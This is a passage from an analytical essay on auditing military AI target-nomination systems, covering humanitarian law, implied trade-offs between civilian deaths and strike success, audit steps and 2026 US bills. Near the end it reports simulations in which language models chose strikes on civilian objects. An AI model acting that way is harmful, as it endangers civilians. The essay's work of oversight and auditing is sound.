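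An attack breaches Article 57 when a less harmful option was feasible and nobody looked for it. A general preference for striking targets at home is not by itself a breach, because an officer can still look for a less harmful option before each attack. There may be none if the target never travels alone or is about to order an attack. But a program that never displays such options makes a breach likely.

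### Doubt about the man and doubt about the civilians

The Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt", but neither its text nor state practice gives a percentage. Schmitt and Schauss argue that the acceptable doubt depends on the target's value. In simplified form, their test for attacking a person is

value of the attack × probability that he is a fighter > harm of killing a civilian × probability that he is one

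If a targeted man has a 0.9 chance of being a fighter, the value of killing him if he is one has to exceed a ninth of the harm of killing a civilian by mistake. If the chance is 0.6, the value has to exceed two-thirds of that harm, six times as much. A military that lowers a score threshold to find more foot soldiers accepts more doubt about men whose deaths are worth less to it. By this reasoning, junior targets need the most careful identification, but the officers who spoke to Abraham described 20-second checks for them.

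The legal philosopher Adil Haque, whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, would demand still more certainty because he thinks killing an innocent person is worse than failing to kill a dangerous one. Schmitt and Schauss reject this as a moral argument from outside the law. But they agree that even when an attacker is certain enough about a target to attack, the attacker must use any feasible means to resolve the remaining doubt.

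Lawyers also disagree about how to count civilians who might be present. Suppose two people live in a house, and there is a one-in-ten chance that 50 relatives have moved in. Schmitt and Schauss would multiply harm by its probability, which gives 2 + (0.1 × 50) = 7. The earlier examples calculate expected deaths the same way. A Harvard manual on air warfare counts only harm that is more likely than not, which gives 2. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations would count harm in full if an attacker reasonably expects it and ignore it if it is speculative, which gives either 52 or 2.

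With a casualty cut-off of 5, the choice between these methods determines whether a superior sees the strike. Engineers who write software to estimate casualties have to pick one, perhaps without knowing that the lawyers disagree.

### What a commander should have foreseen

The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia gave the best-known answer in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994. His troops shelled and sniped at the city's residents. In one incident, two shells hit a crowd of about 200 people at a football match, including many children and a significant number of soldiers.

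In 2003 the judges at Galić's trial asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. They found that an attack on this crowd would clearly have been excessive even with soldiers present. They convicted Galić of crimes against civilians during the siege, and the appeal judges raised his sentence to life imprisonment.

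Under the "reasonable use" standard, an officer who reads "3 civilians expected" on a screen cannot simply rely on that number if a quick search of phone records would have shown that dozens of relatives had moved in. It is harder to say what information was "available" when a program calculated the option of striking on the road and then discarded it, because the military had the information but the officer did not. An audit therefore needs to record what the program calculated as well as what it displayed.

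### Many lawful attacks and one unlawful pattern

In the Kupreškić case, decided in 2000, trial judges at the same tribunal remarked that repeated attacks on military targets might together be unlawful, even if each one alone fell in a grey area between lawful and unlawful. The case concerned a 1993 massacre by Bosnian Croat forces in the village of Ahmići, in which more than a hundred Muslim civilians died. The judges did not need this point to decide the case, because the attackers had deliberately killed civilians.

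A committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor criticised the idea in its June 2000 report on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, in which about 500 civilians died. The committee called the judges' remark progressive but unclear, and concluded that a series of lawful attacks does not become a crime just because there are many of them. It preferred to read the remark as calling for an overall comparison of civilian deaths with the aims of the campaign. It recommended that the prosecutor open no investigation.

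The committee's objection is strong where each attack was lawful. It is weaker against a setting that repeats the same fault in every attack, because the individual attacks may then have been unlawful. If a program omits the option of attacking on the road for a thousand men, an auditor need only show that in many of the strikes nobody considered a feasible precaution, not that a thousand lawful strikes were unlawful in total.

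The committee also wrote that a few failures do not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases. This gives error rates some legal weight. A military could defend its strikes on homes by showing that the target was nearly always there, but it would have to produce the figures.

### The 200-metre standard

In August 1995 Croatian forces under General Ante Gotovina shelled several towns held by Croatian Serbs. The tribunal's trial judges had to decide whether the gunners had aimed at military targets or at the towns themselves. They treated shells that landed within 200 metres of a known target as aimed at it, and shells that landed farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. In 2011 they sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison.

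The appeal judges overturned the convictions in 2012 by three votes to two. All five agreed that the trial judges had not linked the 200-metre figure to any evidence of the guns' accuracy. They did not object to using a distance as such. An auditor who sets a limit, such as a maximum age of one hour for a phone location, should therefore record the data that support it.

The case also included Croatian artillery fire on an apartment building in Knin, where the gunners believed the Croatian Serb leader, Milan Martić, might be at home. The trial judges found the risk to civilians excessive because the artillery had only a slight chance of hitting him. The prosecution had argued, in a passage quoted by Schmitt and Schauss, that the advantage of an attack is the value of the target adjusted for the likelihood of hitting it. The appeal judges were not satisfied with the trial judges' reasoning,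 because it contained no concrete assessment of the military advantage and no findings on the casualties. To prove that a strike was disproportionate, an auditor needs evidence of both the military advantage and the civilian harm. It may be easier to show that a feasible alternative existed.

### Israel's targeted killings judgment

Two human rights organisations petitioned Israel's Supreme Court over the state's policy of killing members of Palestinian armed groups. By their figures, Israel had killed close to 300 members by the end of 2005, along with about 150 civilians near them, or roughly one civilian for every two targets.

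The court refused to declare the policy always lawful or always unlawful and held that the legality of each attack depends on its own facts. It set four conditions:

- The army needs thoroughly verified information on the person's identity and activity, and the burden of proof on it is heavy.
- It may not kill him if it can use a less harmful means, such as arrest, without too great a risk to soldiers or civilians.
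- An independent investigation must follow the attack.
- Any harm to civilians nearby must be proportionate.

To illustrate proportionality, the Supreme Court of Israel imagined a sniper firing from the balcony of his home. Soldiers may shoot back even if they hit an innocent neighbour or passer-by, but they may not bomb the house from the air if that would hurt dozens of residents and passers-by. The case against bombing should be even stronger when the target is a man asleep in bed, because he is not an immediate threat as the sniper is, although the judges did not discuss that case.

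On military questions, the judges would ask only whether a reasonable commander could have made the decision. They regarded proportionality as a legal question on which judges are the experts, though they left commanders a margin within which several answers are acceptable. This weakens the argument that outsiders should not examine a trade-off rate. But the court expected to review attacks only afterwards, mainly by checking the investigators' work, and did not consider how a military might examine a general rule before using it.

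### The Shehadeh strike

On 22 July 2002 an Israeli aircraft dropped a one-ton bomb on a house in Gaza City to kill Salah Shehadeh, the head of Hamas's operational branch. The bomb killed Shehadeh, his wife Layla, his 15-year-old daughter Iman and another Hamas member. The official count of uninvolved civilians killed was 13, most of whom died in a garage and huts next to the house. After a petition to the Supreme Court, the government agreed to an inquiry. The government's *Salah Shehadeh-Special Investigatory Commission*, published in 2011, summarises the inquiry's findings.

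The planners knew that Shehadeh's family might be with him, and had twice called off the strike because his daughter was in the house. The summary does not cover what they believed about her on the night of the bombing. Their information about the neighbouring buildings was incomplete and inconsistent. The security service had spent a long time gathering intelligence on Shehadeh but only a few days on the people around him.

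The planners had considered other ways of attacking him, at his various homes or while he was moving. They dropped these options because he kept changing houses, soldiers and civilians would be at risk, and success was uncertain. Then they had what the commission called "optimal conditions" of time and place, which might not recur. The commissioners concluded that the decision-makers had given too much weight to striking at once and too little to the risk to civilians. Making location certainty the objective leads to this misjudgment, as it did in 2002 without any software.

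The commissioners called the harm disproportionate "in hindsight", which is not the legal test, but found no crime and recommended no disciplinary action. Chapa (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, separates two questions that people often confuse: whether someone is to blame, which depends on the evidence that person had, and whether the results were just, which depends on what actually happened. The commissioners answered the second question firmly. On the first, they accepted that the officials had expected proportionate harm and attributed that mistake to poor intelligence.

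Friedman writes in *Deaths in 2002 Shehadeh killing came from faulty intel* that the Israeli group Yesh Gvul called the commission's report a whitewash and promised another petition. The three commissioners were a retired judge, a retired general and a former security service agent, and they reported more than eight years after the strike.

Their recommendations are still useful. They told the security services to transcribe every decision meeting as it happens and keep the transcript until any outside review is over. They also wanted the services to highlight gaps in the intelligence and tell ministers about serious disagreements. A nomination program could follow the same advice by storing rejected options and marking estimates that rest on poor data.

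### The duty to investigate, and rulings since 2025

On 4 September 2009 Georg Klein, a German colonel in Afghanistan, ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen near Kunduz. The bombs killed dozens of people, including two sons of a villager named Abdul Hanan. German prosecutors closed their investigation after concluding that Klein had believed only insurgents were present. He had relied on an informant, whom his staff had questioned repeatedly.

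In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths, even though they happened in Afghanistan, and that its investigation had been adequate. The judges did not rule on whether the strike was lawful. They accepted that prosecutors did not have to establish the exact number of deaths, because Klein's criminal liability depended mainly on what he had believed. An investigation can therefore satisfy the court without comparing estimated and actual deaths, which an auditor needs. The judgment does not bind the United States or Israel, which are outside the European system.

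No court appears to have ruled on the objective of a target-nomination system, but two judgments from July 2025 bear on the question. In one, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. Whoever fired the missile had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but the judges did not excuse the mistake because they found that nobody had taken proper measures to verify the target.

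In the other, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint by Yemenis whose relatives had died in a US drone strike in 2012. The complainants argued that Germany had to act because the United States used its German air base at Ramstein to relay data for such strikes. The judges held that Germany can owe protection to people abroad if its connection to the danger is close enough and there is a serious risk of systematic violations of international law. They examined the general American criteria for choosing targets, not only the strike that killed the complainants' relatives, and found no such risk because they thought the criteria were legally defensible.

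### Who plans or decides upon an attack

Most of these rulings concern a single attack and what its commander knew. The engineers who made location certainty the objective may have done so years earlier, with no target in mind. The officer who approves the strike on the flat did not choose that objective and may never have heard of it, so both the officer and the engineers can truthfully say that someone else made the choice.

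The duties to verify targets and to choose less harmful methods fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which suggests particular acts rather than a general policy. States have argued about how far down the ranks the duties extend. Switzerland accepted them only for commanders of a battalion or larger unit until it withdrew that reservation in 2005. The drafters had little reason in 1977 to consider people who set one rule for thousands of future attacks.

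The wording fairly easily covers an officer who lowers a score threshold in the evening because the list is too short, since that officer is deciding who will be attacked that night. It probably also covers a high command that, during a war, orders its forces to strike junior militants in their homes, because the order sets the method for a large group of attacks on a known enemy. It is much harder to apply to an engineer who chose the training label in peacetime.

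Quéguiner offers some support for including people further back in the chain of decisions. He writes that such a chain has as many levels of liability as links, and that intelligence services are responsible if they supply unreliable information. A program that estimates a man's location does the work of an intelligence analyst, so its makers could be seen as a link in the chain. However, Quéguiner was writing about information on particular targets, and a general formula is one step further removed.

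The duty of constant care could also cover these settings, because it applies to "military operations" and not just attacks. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol defines these operations as movements, manoeuvres and other activities by armed forces "with a view to combat". A military unit that adjusts its targeting software during a war seems to qualify, but a private company developing a product in peacetime probably does not. Schmitt and Schauss agree that the duty is a separate obligation, though they call it "rather ill-defined". They cite the US manual for the narrower view that the duty adds nothing beyond the planning and conduct of attacks.

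Israel's Supreme Court held that people who plan or decide on attacks against Israel take a direct part in hostilities, but that those who provide general strategic analysis do not. If the same distinction determined who must take precautions, it would count the high command among the planners and exclude most engineers. The comparison is only suggestive, because the court was deciding whom Israel may attack.

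The gap is smaller for states than for individuals. A state is responsible for its armed forces as a whole, so a court need not decide which officer or engineer was at fault, but it would still have to decide which precautions were feasible. An officer whose screen shows only the flat may have no time to find another option. On a narrow reading of feasibility, the missing option is just one of the circumstances at the time, while on a broader reading the state failed to take a precaution when it built or bought a program that could not show the road.

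The broader reading is more convincing, because otherwise a military could escape the duty by designing systems that make precautions impossible. It also has some precedent. The Shehadeh commissioners held that the shortage of time to study the neighbouring buildings explained the failure but did not justify it. The committee on the NATO bombing wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence. The UN mission on the Minab school strike blamed a failure to update a database, and that failure began years before anyone planned the attack. Chapa similarly argues that military institutions have a moral duty to improve their commanders' ability to predict harm, through training and better algorithms.

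This argument has limits, because the law does not oblige a state to buy the best equipment and so can hardly oblige every army to own software that compares a man's home with his daily route as places to strike him. But an army that already tracks his phone all day has most of the data it needs for that comparison. If it uses the data only to send an alert when he comes home, it will struggle to argue that looking for a safer moment was not feasible.

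### Whether the trade-off can lawfully be a number

Engineers could avoid much of this difficulty by giving civilian deaths an explicit weight in the objective, but many lawyers dislike the idea. When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, some delegates objected that proportionality compares things that have no common measure. Schmitt and Schauss consider it impossible to express the value of an attack's effect mathematically, even though they write their own tests as formulas. A weight fixed in advance also leaves out facts that nobody foresaw when setting it, such as a dialysis patient next door or an attack that the target is about to order. And if Dorsey is right about anchoring, officers will treat the number as permission.

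Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, expects software to make targeting law more objective. The law leaves commanders a wide margin of judgement, but programs need precise parameters, so someone has to turn qualitative judgements into quantitative ones. The formal models described earlier were attempts to write down such parameters.

Supporters of an explicit number can add that the trade-off exists even if no one writes the number down, since choosing the flat implies a rate of at least 12.5. Critics can answer that the acceptable rate depends on the target's importance, which a fixed weight would ignore. That argument is a good defence of an officer who weighs each case, but not of a program that ranks only by location certainty, because the program already gives civilian deaths zero weight, whoever the target is.

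The Protocol does not forbid a military to put a number on civilian harm, but whether the number is lawful depends on how the military uses it. With a weight of 0.1 per death, the program would rank the road above the flat, and an officer would still have to judge whether the strike on the road was lawful. A limit that blocks strikes or refers them to a superior is also compatible with the law, as long as officers still assess the strikes below it. But if a program approves every strike under a certain ratio and nobody considers the particular facts, nobody has made the judgement that the law requires.

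The appeal judgment in Gotovina also suggests that whoever sets the number should be able to explain it. For a weight on civilian deaths, this means recording who chose it, which alternatives they considered, and which kinds of target they meant it for.

A military may still prefer not to write the weight down, because a written record could become evidence against the person who signed it. An auditor who wants the weight recorded may first have to agree with the military on who will be allowed to read it.

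## Carrying out the audit

Nobody appears to have published an audit of what a target-nomination system maximises, so auditors have no standard procedure. A workable procedure has six steps. It starts with documents, because an auditor who starts with the strikes can spend months on individual cases without finding the rule that connects them.

### Put the settings and their approvers on paper

The auditor first asks for everything that shapes the list of nominations: the objective, the labels on the training data, the score thresholds, the age at which a phone location expires, and the work targets for analysts. For each item, the auditor needs the value, the dates it applied, the name of whoever approved it and the alternatives that person considered. Some work targets exist only as a commander's remark at a morning meeting, so the auditor has to interview analysts as well as read files.

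The system may have no written objective. The requirements document may specify speed and accuracy while the code follows a formula that a contractor wrote. The auditor can then put the formula into one sentence, such as "The program proposes each man at the time and place where his location is most certain", and ask both the commander and the engineers to sign or correct it. If their corrections differ, they have been running the system with different ideas of what it does.

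Documents can also be wrong about the settings in use. If the approved threshold was 80 all month and the program nominated men rated 74, someone lowered it without recording the change. Retraining the program can have the same effect without anyone changing the threshold. If the new version rates everyone five points higher, a threshold of 80 admits men who used to score 75. The usual sign is a sudden jump in nominations on the day of an update.

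No one will remember approving some of the settings, probably including the training labels. For those settings, the auditor should leave the approver's name blank rather than enter the current commander's.

### Get the options that the program discarded

The implied trade-off rate depends on what else the program could have proposed, so the auditor needs more than a log of approved strikes. For each nomination, the records should show every option the program scored, with its time, place, probability of success and expected civilian deaths, and what the officers rejected. The figures have to be the ones staff had at the time, so the auditor can't use estimates timestamped after the strike.

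Many programs probably log only the option they select, and others never generate more than one. For example, a program that sends an alert when a man comes home has no list of places where he might be alone. In either case, the auditor has to reconstruct the alternatives for a sample of men from their location histories. An analyst who knows that a strike killed a family will tend to judge the alternatives too favorably, so whoever reconstructs them should see only the data that existed before the strike and should not know its outcome.

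Records also go missing, which the auditor can detect by comparing the log with an independent list, such as the air force's record of weapons released. If the log omits 5 per cent of all strikes but 30 per cent of those with known civilian deaths, the gaps are unlikely to be accidental. The auditor should also draw the sample, because a unit that chose it could leave out the same strikes.

### Calculate the rate for each choice

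Suppose the log contains four men whom the program proposed striking at home at night, with one discarded option for each. Dividing the extra deaths from the proposed strike, compared with the discarded option, by the extra probability of success gives the rate.

| Discarded option (invented figures) | Home: success, deaths | Discarded option: success, deaths | Extra deaths ÷ extra success | Rate accepted |
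|---|---|---|---|---|
| A garage he visits at noon | 0.9, 6 | 0.8, 1 | 5 ÷ 0.1 | At least 50 |
| The road to work | 0.9, 6 | 0.5, 1 | 5 ÷ 0.4 | At least 12.5 |
| An orchard he tends alone | 0.9, 3 | 0.85, 0 | 3 ÷ 0.05 | At least 60 |
| A bus stop | 0.9, 2 | 0.4, 1 | 1 ÷ 0.5 | At least 2 |

The rates range from 2 to 60 civilian deaths per additional expected success. Nobody chose that range. It results from differences in the targets' routines, such as one man tending an orchard and another taking the bus.

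These are minimums, so the spread does not prove that the choices were inconsistent. A commander willing to accept 60 deaths per extra success for any of these men would have chosen all four homes. But if a commander says that 20 is the most anyone should accept, the program's choices in the garage and orchard cases exceeded that limit, and the commander may not have known.

The auditor should list the choices one by one, with the highest rates at the top, because an average would hide the disagreement. Across all four men, striking at home adds 14 expected deaths and 1.05 expected successes, or about 13 deaths per additional success. That average is close to the rate for the road but doesn't show the rate for the orchard.

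High rates often come from dividing by a small number, so a small error in that number can change the rate a lot. If the true chance of success in the orchard is 0.88, the rate is 150, but if it is 0.8, the rate is 30. If it is 0.9 or more, there is no trade-off, because the orchard is at least as good on both counts. The auditor should therefore give a range for each rate and print the extra deaths and the extra success beside it, since "three more deaths for a 5-point better chance" is harder to misread than "60".

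The calculation also treats the four men as equally important. Suppose killing the man with the orchard is worth five times as much as killing the man on the road, the man with the garage four times as much, and the man at the bus stop a sixth as much. Dividing each rate by the man's relative value gives 12.5 for the garage and the road and 12 for the orchard and the bus stop. The choices would then look like those of a careful commander. A military that defends its choices this way should be able to show that staff recorded those values in the files before the choice, and that the program used them. A program that ranks only by location certainty did not use them, so any match between its choices and those values would be luck.

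### Rerun past nominations with one setting changed

An auditor who has the old data and the old version of the software can change one setting, rerun the system, and see which proposals change.

| Setting changed | Proposals that move away from the home | Expected successes | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.6 | 17 |
| Subtract 0.05 for each expected death | Garage, orchard | 3.45 | 9 |
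| Subtract 0.1 for each expected death | Garage, road, orchard | 3.05 | 4 |
| Cap of 5 expected deaths per strike | Garage, road | 3.1 | 7 |
| Treat chances within 0.1 of each other as equal and pick the option with fewer deaths | Garage, orchard | 3.45 | 9 |

Subtracting 0.05 per death cuts expected deaths by almost half and expected successes by about 4 per cent. The rule in the last row gives the same result, and a military that dislikes assigning a value to a civilian death might find it easier to adopt. The rule still implies such a value, though an odd one, because a military following it would give up a tenth of a chance of success to spare one person but not slightly more to spare fifty.

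The auditor should first rerun the nominations without changing any settings. Some proposals may come out differently anyway, because someone has deleted old phone data or because the software has a random element. If 40 out of 1,000 differ in this rerun, a setting change that alters 45 has probably had very little effect.

Changing one setting at a time can miss how two settings interact. Suppose the system also has a rule that excludes any option with a chance of success below 0.6. This rule always excludes the road and the bus stop, so doubling the penalty from 0.05 to 0.1 changes nothing in these four cases. An auditor who tested only the penalty would conclude that a heavier one is pointless, when in fact the 0.6 rule is blocking its effect. After testing each setting alone, the auditor should retest in pairs the settings that seemed to have no effect.

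A rerun shows what the program would have proposed, but its death figures are still the military's own estimates. It cannot predict how the men would have behaved once strikes moved from homes to roads. It also cannot test the effect of a quota, because a quota changes how people work. To test that effect, the auditor could give two groups of analysts the same 50 files, tell one group that it has to finish reviewing them by evening, and compare how many names each group rejects.

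### Compare the estimates with what happened

So far the auditor has relied on the system's own figures. The fifth step is to check them against what happened in a random sample of strikes, including strikes nobody complained about.

Suppose the sample contains 50 strikes on homes, each estimated to kill 3 civilians. An independent count finds 400 dead instead of 150, an average of 8 per strike. If the estimate for the man with the road was too low by the same factor, the strike on his home would kill 16 people instead of 6, and the rate for choosing it would rise from 12.5 to 37.5. Because such errors differ from house to house, the auditor should look at the worst cases as well as the average.

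The probabilities need the same test. If the program gave each of the 50 men a 0.9 chance of being at home and only 35 were there, the true figure is nearer 0.7. The garage, at 0.8, would then have been better than the home on both the chance of finding the man and civilian deaths. With an accurate probability, the program would have rejected the home even if it gave civilian deaths no weight.

Because the air force struck the homes, nobody learns whether the estimates for the garage and the orchard were right. An auditor can partly test such estimates without a strike. If the program predicts that a man will be at the garage at noon, a drone can watch the garage then, and someone can record whether he came and how many people were near him. A few hundred such observations would test the discarded options as well as the chosen ones, but they would take drone hours that commanders want for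 other things.

The counts can be wrong because footage from above does not show people under rubble, and because the unit that made the estimate has a reason to confirm it. Real outcomes vary around an estimate, so if 45 of 50 records give exactly the number of deaths that staff expected, someone has probably copied the estimate into the box for the result.

The United States has rules for assessing civilian harm after strikes, as part of the programme that Hegseth cut in 2025. Just Security reports that the rules remain intact on paper. Even at full strength, the programme's staff mostly assessed whether a particular strike had harmed civilians, not whether a threshold or a ranking rule had caused harm across hundreds of strikes. But an auditor would need the records of those assessments to study the wider pattern, so the cuts weaken the only step of the audit that software cannot do alone.

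### Have a named person accept or change the result

The last step is to give the results to someone with the authority to change the settings and require a decision, because a report alone may change nothing. For the four men, that person could sign a statement with two options: "To raise the chance of success by 5 percentage points, this system proposed a strike expected to kill three more civilians. I accept this rule for targets of this rank, or I change it as follows."

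Whoever controls the setting should sign for it. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act Text* (2026), a bill by Senator Adam Schiff, shows how easily a law can assign responsibility to someone else. It would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements "regardless of the degree to which artificial intelligence contributed" to recommending the target. This would stop a commander from blaming the software, but the commander of a single strike usually did not choose the objective and cannot change it. The law would therefore also need to hold someone more senior accountable for the rule itself, which the words "class of engagements" might allow.

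Signing can turn into a routine, much as approving targets did for the officer who called himself a stamp. Warning signs include the same wording every quarter, a signature within minutes of delivery, and a list of settings that no audit has ever changed. A simple test is to ask the signer to give the highest accepted rate from memory. A signature also means little if the signer can't practically change the rule, for example because the company that owns the code would need a year and a new contract to do it.

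### Testing a system from outside

Some auditors will not get the code or the logs, and a language model has no written objective to ask for. Auditors can still give the system invented cases and record what it proposes.

Drinkall's 90 simulated crises, described earlier, are the fullest published example. Drinkall set them in three regions to test whether a model's tolerance for civilian harm depended on where the civilians lived. Drinkall measured the casualty values of the strikes, how often a model chose civilian targets, and how often it chose targets with both civilian and military uses. All three models chose strikes on civilian objects. The breach rates, apparently the share of runs with at least one such strike, ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent.

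Testing each model with a single question would not have revealed the rise in harm from the early turns to the late ones, so an auditor should include long scenarios as well as short ones.

Drinkall does not claim that any response in these crises was the correct one, or that the results predict how a version adapted for military use would behave. An auditor would have to test the version in service, with the instructions and data its operators give it, and repeat the test after every update.

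A simpler design can yield the trade-off rate that these simulations could not. The auditor has the system choose between a strike on the home and one on the road, keeps the chances of success at 0.9 and 0.5 and the expected deaths on the road at 1, and gradually raises the expected deaths at home. If the system still proposes the home at 6 deaths but switches to the road at 9, its rate lies between (6 − 1) ÷ 0.4 = 12.5 and (9 − 1) ÷ 0.4 = 20. A program that ranks by location certainty will never switch, even at 500 deaths. A language model may switch at 7 in one run and at 15 in the next, or its proposal may change when "flat" is replaced with "residence". The auditor should therefore repeat every case many times in different words and report how often the model proposed the home at each number of deaths.

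Such tests could be part of a framework that US law already requires. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the US defence authorization act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standardised framework for assessing the AI models it uses. The officials who write it will decide whether it covers tolerance for civilian harm or only things like accuracy and security.

### Weapons reviews and Directive 3000.09

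The oldest instrument an auditor might use is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but its own directives require legal reviews of weapons.

These reviews can miss the objective of a nomination system. A program that only makes recommendations may not count as a weapon. It is easier to classify as part of a method of warfare, especially if methods include the time and place of an attack, as Quéguiner holds for precautions. Even then, the reviewer asks whether the law prohibits the system's use. A program that proposes men's homes could pass with its ranking rule unchanged, because some strikes on homes are lawful. The review also takes place before the system enters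 service, while officers may change the threshold at any time afterwards. A state could close most of this gap by reviewing the program together with its settings and treating a major change of setting as a new method, although Article 36 does not oblige it to publish the result.

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023, governs autonomous weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). With a nomination system, a person makes the formal decision, so the directive's central safeguard is already met without anyone examining what the software maximises.

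### What the 2026 bills would reach

The House of Representatives wants to widen the directive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes a provision covering AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including those for target development. Targets are nominated during target development, so this is the clearest attempt by either chamber to regulate target-nomination systems. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls it a "big change". Clark argues that the experts on a conventional planning staff come from many fields and check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its answer. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also favours oversight by Congress but worries that lawmakers will be slow to loosen restrictions as the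 technology improves.

The House provision leaves the content of the revised directive to the Pentagon. According to Just Security, the directive would have to cover subjects including auditability, testing and human responsibility. The Pentagon could cover all of these subjects without stating an objective or calculating a trade-off.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version contains more detail. Section 1647, whose text is on the website Bill Sponsor, would require systems to keep records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions", as far as practicable, so that others can review engagements afterwards. The records need not include the options the program discarded. Before development begins, officials would also have to verify that the "target selection and engagement logic" accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. This requirement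 comes closer to addressing the objective than anything else in the bills, but even a penalty of 0.0001 per civilian death arguably "accounts for" the risk.

A bigger difficulty is that the section covers only autonomous weapons and AI that supports validating a target, deciding to engage it, acquiring it during the engagement, or developing "engagement parameters" for a target that someone has already designated. Engagement parameters include timing, so the section would probably cover a program that picks the night for a strike on a man already on the list. It might not cover the program that put him on the list, because the text does not mention nomination. That program's makers would say that it only suggests names, while an auditor would answer that its rating supports validation, which includes confirming who the target is. The makers could also cite a separate exception for systems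 "that are not weapon systems".

Some of the other safeguards would also miss the problem:

- The section sorts AI capabilities into two risk levels, with lighter testing for the lower one. The definitions turn on personal data, data integrity and the military's ability to do its job. Neither mentions civilians, although a more general clause says that the sorting should reflect the risk to them.
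- A central repository would collect failures, near misses and cases in which a system selected targets against the commander's intent. A program that proposes a family's home because its objective says so has worked as designed, so nobody would have an incident to report.
- A verification lasts three years and also covers any "substantially similar variant". The Pentagon could decide that the same software with a lower threshold is such a variant, though other clauses call for monitoring of changes in data and use.

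The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would be responsible for the testing. The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the director's office by two-thirds. By its own terms, the section is also temporary, lasting until the technology needs less direct oversight.

The committee took much of this language from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Several other senators introduced bills of their own, and parts of them would suit an auditor better:

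| Senator | Useful to an auditor | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Kelly | Records of selection data and logic for any AI capability the Pentagon operates; a permanent civilian harm office | Certification covers only weapons that can act without supervision |
| Adam Schiff | Tests with realistic numbers of civilians present; an accountable commander | A name for whoever sets the objective |
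| Kirsten Gillibrand | Documentation and audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses | A list of what the records must contain |
| Elissa Slotkin | Error rates no worse than a trained human's, as a condition for waiving a ban | Harm from strikes that hit the right man |

Kelly's Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, has the widest scope for records because it covers any "artificial intelligence capability", not just those used at certain stages of an engagement. Schiff's would also require records of decision-making and target selection for later review, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Slotkin's error rate shows the limits of testing for accuracy. In the example of the four men, the program might find the right man nine times in ten, better than most human analysts, and still select the home over the orchard. Just Security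 concludes that none of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm specific to AI, and that they do not address reviews after a strike.

None of this was law in early December 2026. The House had passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. On 3 December, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards passing the defence bill in one package with a measure to keep the government open past 11 December. Thune said the text could come out that weekend, but the two parties were still negotiating (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert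 Shutdown, Fund Military*).

An auditor would benefit most from a final version that combines the House's scope with the Senate's record-keeping. Much will depend on how Pentagon lawyers interpret "validation" if only the Senate's section survives. If only the House's section survives, the useful work will fall to whoever drafts the new directive.

### Secrecy and the auditor's independence

Militaries have good reasons to keep settings secret. If an enemy learns that strikes expected to kill more than five civilians need a general's approval, its commanders can keep six civilians nearby. If its fighters learn that a phone location expires after an hour, they can move every 50 minutes. If they learn which habits raise a person's score, they can drop those habits. Even a rule that protects civilians could be dangerous to publish, because a ban on striking homes would give fighters a reason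 to stay at home with their families.

This argument against publishing the settings does not rule out showing them to auditors with security clearances, whom militaries already allow to see secrets of this kind. Possible auditors in the United States include the Pentagon's inspector general, who has examined the department's civilian harm programme before; the operational test office; the Government Accountability Office; and the cleared staff of congressional committees. Israel's state comptroller has the power to audit the military.

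Security clearance for an auditor is easier to arrange than independence. An auditor who reports to the commander who set the quota will find it hard to say that the quota was the problem, and a company that sells its software on speed is a poor judge of the harm that speed causes. The proposed cut to the test office shows that the department under examination can also ask for its examiner to have less money. Even a cleared auditor depends on insiders to say where to look, and would learn more from an analyst who knows that the threshold drops on slow days than from the system's manuals. Kelly's bill and section 1647 would both let operators report concerns about a system "without fear of reprisal".

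A military could make a good deal public without helping an enemy much. The US instruction on collateral damage estimates is a useful model because anyone can read the formula, but the table of population densities is blank. A military could likewise say whether its objective contains a term for civilians without giving the weight. It could also publish the share of strikes on homes that took place when the target was absent, the ratio of actual to estimated deaths, the number of choices audited and the office that accepted the results. Under Kelly's bill on autonomous weapons, testing standards would similarly go on a public website, unclassified as far as practicable, while the defence committees would hear about incidents in classified briefings twice a year.

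The rates themselves are harder to publish safely. A newspaper could easily misreport "at least 60 deaths per extra expected success" as 60 deaths per strike, when the strike in question was expected to kill three people. An enemy might also infer the rule behind a detailed table. Publishing the rates in broad bands a year or two later, once the settings have changed, would reduce both risks. But that would be too late to help anyone living under the current settings, so the cleared auditor must be able to get a setting changed while the system is in use.

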